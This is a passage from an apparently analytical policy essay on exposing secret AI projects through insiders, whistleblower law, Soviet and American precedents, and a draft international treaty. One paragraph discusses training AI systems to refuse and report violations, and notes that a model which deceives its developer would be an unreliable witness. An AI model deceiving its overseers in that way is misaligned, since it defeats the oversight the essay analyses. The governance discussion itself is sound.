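Automation could move a project from the bottom of the table to the top. Scher points out that most AI research still needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems can do the research. Each researcher replaced by an AI system is one fewer potential witness. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that when a developer first builds an AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, it will keep the AI secret for some months, and only a few teams, the leadership and security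 staff will know what it can do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more extreme case, a project in which one person has exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

The formula understates how much a small team helps keep a secret, because p probably falls along with n. A manager who needs only ten researchers can choose the most loyal, while one who needs 300 must hire some who will have doubts. The ten also know that the company could easily work out which of them had talked. If a company cut the group from 200 to 10 and the chance that each member reports fell from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would drop from 87% to 1%.

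Even a small research team depends on other people to maintain the data centre, pay for the electricity and approve the spending. These people may notice that a large share of the company's chips has no declared purpose, without knowing what the chips are doing. Their suspicion could be enough for an investigator with the power to demand records, but neither California's law nor China's makes good use of such partial knowledge.

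AI systems could also be made to report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove this training, but the people who removed it would then be witnesses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that making AI systems refuse to violate agreements is probably feasible for the models of their time, given a few years of research, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A model that deceives its developer would also be an unreliable witness. This safeguard would therefore be weakest against the misconduct that people are least likely to notice, although it might work well when a human manager gives an illegal order to a reliable model.

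### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Domestic whistleblower laws assume that the state wants to stop the breach. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is a good test case for when the state is the violator. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons but created no inspectorate. In April 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes and factories with 30,000 to 40,000 staff. Among other work, its scientists engineered microbes to resist antibiotics.

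Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of researching biological weapons, but they didn't know the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who had managed projects to turn glanders and the Marburg virus into weapons, went to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the account. In the early 1990s, British and American experts visited supposedly civilian sites and concluded that they were part of a covert, illegal programme.

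Both men could describe the purpose of the work, which satellite photographs of a laboratory could not show. They were also senior enough to know how the parts fitted together. But Pasechnik defected 15 years after Biopreparat was founded, and in AI a delay of even two years could make a warning useless.

One such defection in 15 years, among at least 30,000 staff, is a rate of about two in a million per person per year, or half of Grimes's lowest estimate. At that rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would have about a 0.2% chance of losing a defector over three years. Many Biopreparat employees probably did not know they were working on weapons. If only one in ten knew, the rate among them would be ten times higher, but the AI project's chance of losing a defector would still be about 2%.

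The Soviet rate may be a poor guide to AI for other reasons. Soviet scientists could seldom travel abroad and faced severe punishment if caught passing on secrets. Researchers who believe a project could kill their own families may have a stronger motive to expose it than Soviet weapons scientists had. An agreement that gave them a safe route to foreign inspectors would also raise the rate. But the rate would have to rise a hundredfold or more before a team of 300 became likely to produce a report within a few years.

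### A secret project in China or the United States

In China, an insider's chances of reporting a breach successfully would depend on which part of the state had ordered it. National leaders might welcome a report that a provincial government was protecting a dangerous laboratory. If the leaders had approved the project themselves, a report to any official hotline would go to the violator. The insider's only other options would be to tell the public or a foreign government, and either could bring a long prison sentence.

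The United States has more independent bodies, but secrecy weakens them too. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs with a workforce that peaked at nearly 129,000, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. At Grimes's lowest rate, a group that size would have about a 70% chance of a leak over three years. Yet the American public learned of the bomb from the government. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the government published an official history five days after it dropped the first bomb on Japan. Most workers had known only their own small task. Insiders had disclosed a great deal by then, but to the Soviet Union.

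Later American cases show how slowly official channels can work. Grimes dates the start of the Tuskegee study's unethical phase to 1947, when doctors withheld penicillin that could have cured the men, and its exposure to 1972. Between 1992 and 1997, the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters about bad forensic work to his superiors, who ignored them. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM in 2013, about six years after it began, by giving classified documents to journalists, and federal prosecutors charged him with espionage. The American advantage over China in exposing government wrongdoing has therefore depended heavily on the press, and often on disclosures that no whistleblower law protected. After such a disclosure, Congress and the courts could at least investigate and order changes.

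An employee of a secret American AI project could not rely on SB 53, which excludes harm from lawful federal activity. Federal whistleblower laws might help, but they don't protect anyone who gives classified information to the public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for a project in which the US government takes direct control of the most advanced AI research. Under its proposal, the law for contractors would protect an insider who reasonably believed a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, even without proof of a "substantial and specific danger".

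Staff could also raise safety concerns through a dissent channel, where a surrogate would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a system like CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

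These proposals would help if the leaders did not know about a danger, but would do little if they knew and had decided to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse's better safeguard for that case is a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block the training of new models. A dissenter could then take concerns to the board, outside the chain of command, as long as the president did not control it in practice.

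### Using insiders to check agreements between states

If a government may be the violator, other governments need their own way to hear from its insiders. Baker and colleagues propose six separate layers of checks on a future AI agreement, three of which rely on people. Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations. Inspectors would interview other staff, who might reveal a violation by accident or through inconsistent answers. National intelligence agencies would look for evidence without the other state's cooperation.

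The plan identifies employees who would know about each type of violation.

| Violation | Who would know |
|---|---|
| A state declares a training run or a use of AI but lies about what it involved | The researchers and engineers involved, the officials who ordered the lie, and anyone who tampered with the monitoring equipment |
| A state secretly uses chips in a data centre that inspectors know about | The same kinds of people, and the staff who manage the data centre |
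| A state hides a whole data centre | The same kinds of people, along with builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments |

A hidden data centre has by far the most witnesses, because it is large and many firms must help to build it, while a false description of a training run may have very few. Some violations would need rare skills, though. To defeat chip-level monitoring, a state would probably need specialists in hardware security, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. Inspectors might be able to identify most of these people and give each a chance to talk.

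*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts similar ideas into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article IX would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, while the researchers' own government could watch for misconduct. The article would also let the officials track where these researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

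Tracking employment could expose a secret project even if nobody talked. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and cite an estimate by the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. If 30 of them left their jobs in the same month and stopped publishing, inspectors would have reason to ask where they had gone, although automation would gradually remove this clue too.

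Article X of the treaty would protect people who give credible information in good faith about a violation or another serious risk of human extinction. It covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or face danger as a result. States could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting, and a confidentiality agreement could not stop a protected report. Retaliation would violate the treaty. Nuclear agreements have no comparable protection. According to Scher and colleagues, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection rules would protect an informant from government retaliation.

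Whistleblowers have little reason to trust a promise of protection from the state they are about to expose, so the draft also obliges members to offer them and their families asylum and safe travel. During the Cold War, a 1949 US law similarly let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families. Family asylum matters because a government can otherwise punish the relatives left behind. But asylum helps only after someone has left the country, and a state could confiscate the passports of everyone on a secret project.

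Secure contact has to work inside the country, so Baker and colleagues propose, as described earlier, that the company send staff on routine visits to a building the inspectors control. During a visit, an employee could also check the company's declarations against their own work. The company would load the relevant claims onto a computer, and representatives of both sides would supervise from where they could not see the screen. An employee who knew only part of the truth, and had never heard of a violation, might then notice that the company had declared far fewer chips for a training run than it used.

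Specialists disagree about how well this would work. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and Scher ranks whistleblowing and intelligence as the best tools against covert projects. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective the personnel layers would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. The Soviet record supports the more cautious view for a well-guarded state programme, though a whistleblower scheme with asylum and regular contact would probably do better.

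Other evidence could make up for some of this weakness. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed US–China agreement called Plan A, write that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. If so, inspectors could rely mainly on counting chips. But Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size, so insiders may be the best way to detect small-scale research. *Additional Research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the plan, says that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain.

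### Surveillance of informants

AI makes it easier for a state to catch people who try to talk. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article by a former CIA officer in the agency's journal, describes how security services can combine cameras, facial recognition and small drones to follow suspected spies and identify the people they meet. In the past, a service might have had the recordings but too few people to watch them. AI can search them automatically, even years later, so a researcher who secretly met a foreign official might go undetected at the time but be imprisoned the next year.

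Routine visits to the inspectors by all relevant staff are a good defence against this kind of surveillance because a visit would no longer be suspicious. A government could still threaten employees beforehand or question them afterwards. In a small team, the content of a report could also reveal its source, even if the inspectors kept the name secret.

The draft treaty makes this last problem worse. It requires the coalition's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese or American engineer's report about a violation in their own country would then go to their own government. Removing the name would not protect the engineer if only six people could have written the report. The treaty would need an explicit exception for withholding such reports from the accused state.

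### False reports and planted informants

Inspectors must also decide whom to believe. Mulligan warns that AI makes false intelligence reports easier to fabricate and harder to detect. Someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to write a consistent story and produce convincing documents and photographs, which once usually required an intelligence agency's help. Rewards would attract some of these people. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when inspectors can independently confirm an allegation. This would remove most of the profit from lying, but honest people would go unpaid when the violator has destroyed the evidence.

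Lie detectors are unlikely to solve the problem. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truthful people with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose it kept that accuracy in interviews with 5,000 researchers, ten of whom were hiding a violation. It would flag almost all of the ten, but also about 100 innocent people, so only about one in eleven of those flagged would be lying. Investigators could treat the result as a reason to look further, as Scher suggests. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

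A state might also plant informants to accuse a rival falsely, learn what inspectors already know, or send inspectors to the wrong place. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any member's territory. A government with something to hide could use these informants to report a series of innocent sites, so that inspectors use up their visits and begin to distrust the next person who comes forward.

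Too much suspicion also means losing good evidence. In the early 1990s Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, offered the CIA notes he had copied from secret Soviet files. The CIA turned him away because it thought the material might be fake. British intelligence accepted the notes, which became one of the most valuable collections ever to leave the KGB. An AI inspectorate that rejected every report it couldn't immediately verify would make the same mistake as the CIA, and its sources would probably be less patient than Mitrokhin and have no other country to approach.

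Physical evidence is the best way to separate honest informants from planted ones. If an employee reports a hidden data centre, inspectors can look for its power supply, its cooling equipment and the chips missing from other sites, but only if they can get in. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse such inspections, although Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. Other members could still learn something from a refusal, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation.

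Governments may resist the arrangement because they see it, with some reason, as a way to recruit spies. Mulligan advises American intelligence officers that many AI workers are uneasy about their work, and that some may respond to the argument that only the United States will develop AI carefully. An interviewer from a rival state could use the same unease to obtain trade secrets or military plans. Baker and colleagues would limit interviewers to questions that both sides had agreed on in advance, so that employees could tell their government if an interviewer asked anything else. They also mention hiring citizens of third countries as interviewers.

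Rewards increase the suspicion. Scher recommends strong incentives and offers the SEC's programme as a model, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may see payments as bribes for their citizens to betray their country. Asylum is easier to defend because it protects people without paying them for information. Even so, China and the United States would each have to make it legal for its citizens to tell a rival about a secret government project, which both now treat as one of the most serious crimes.
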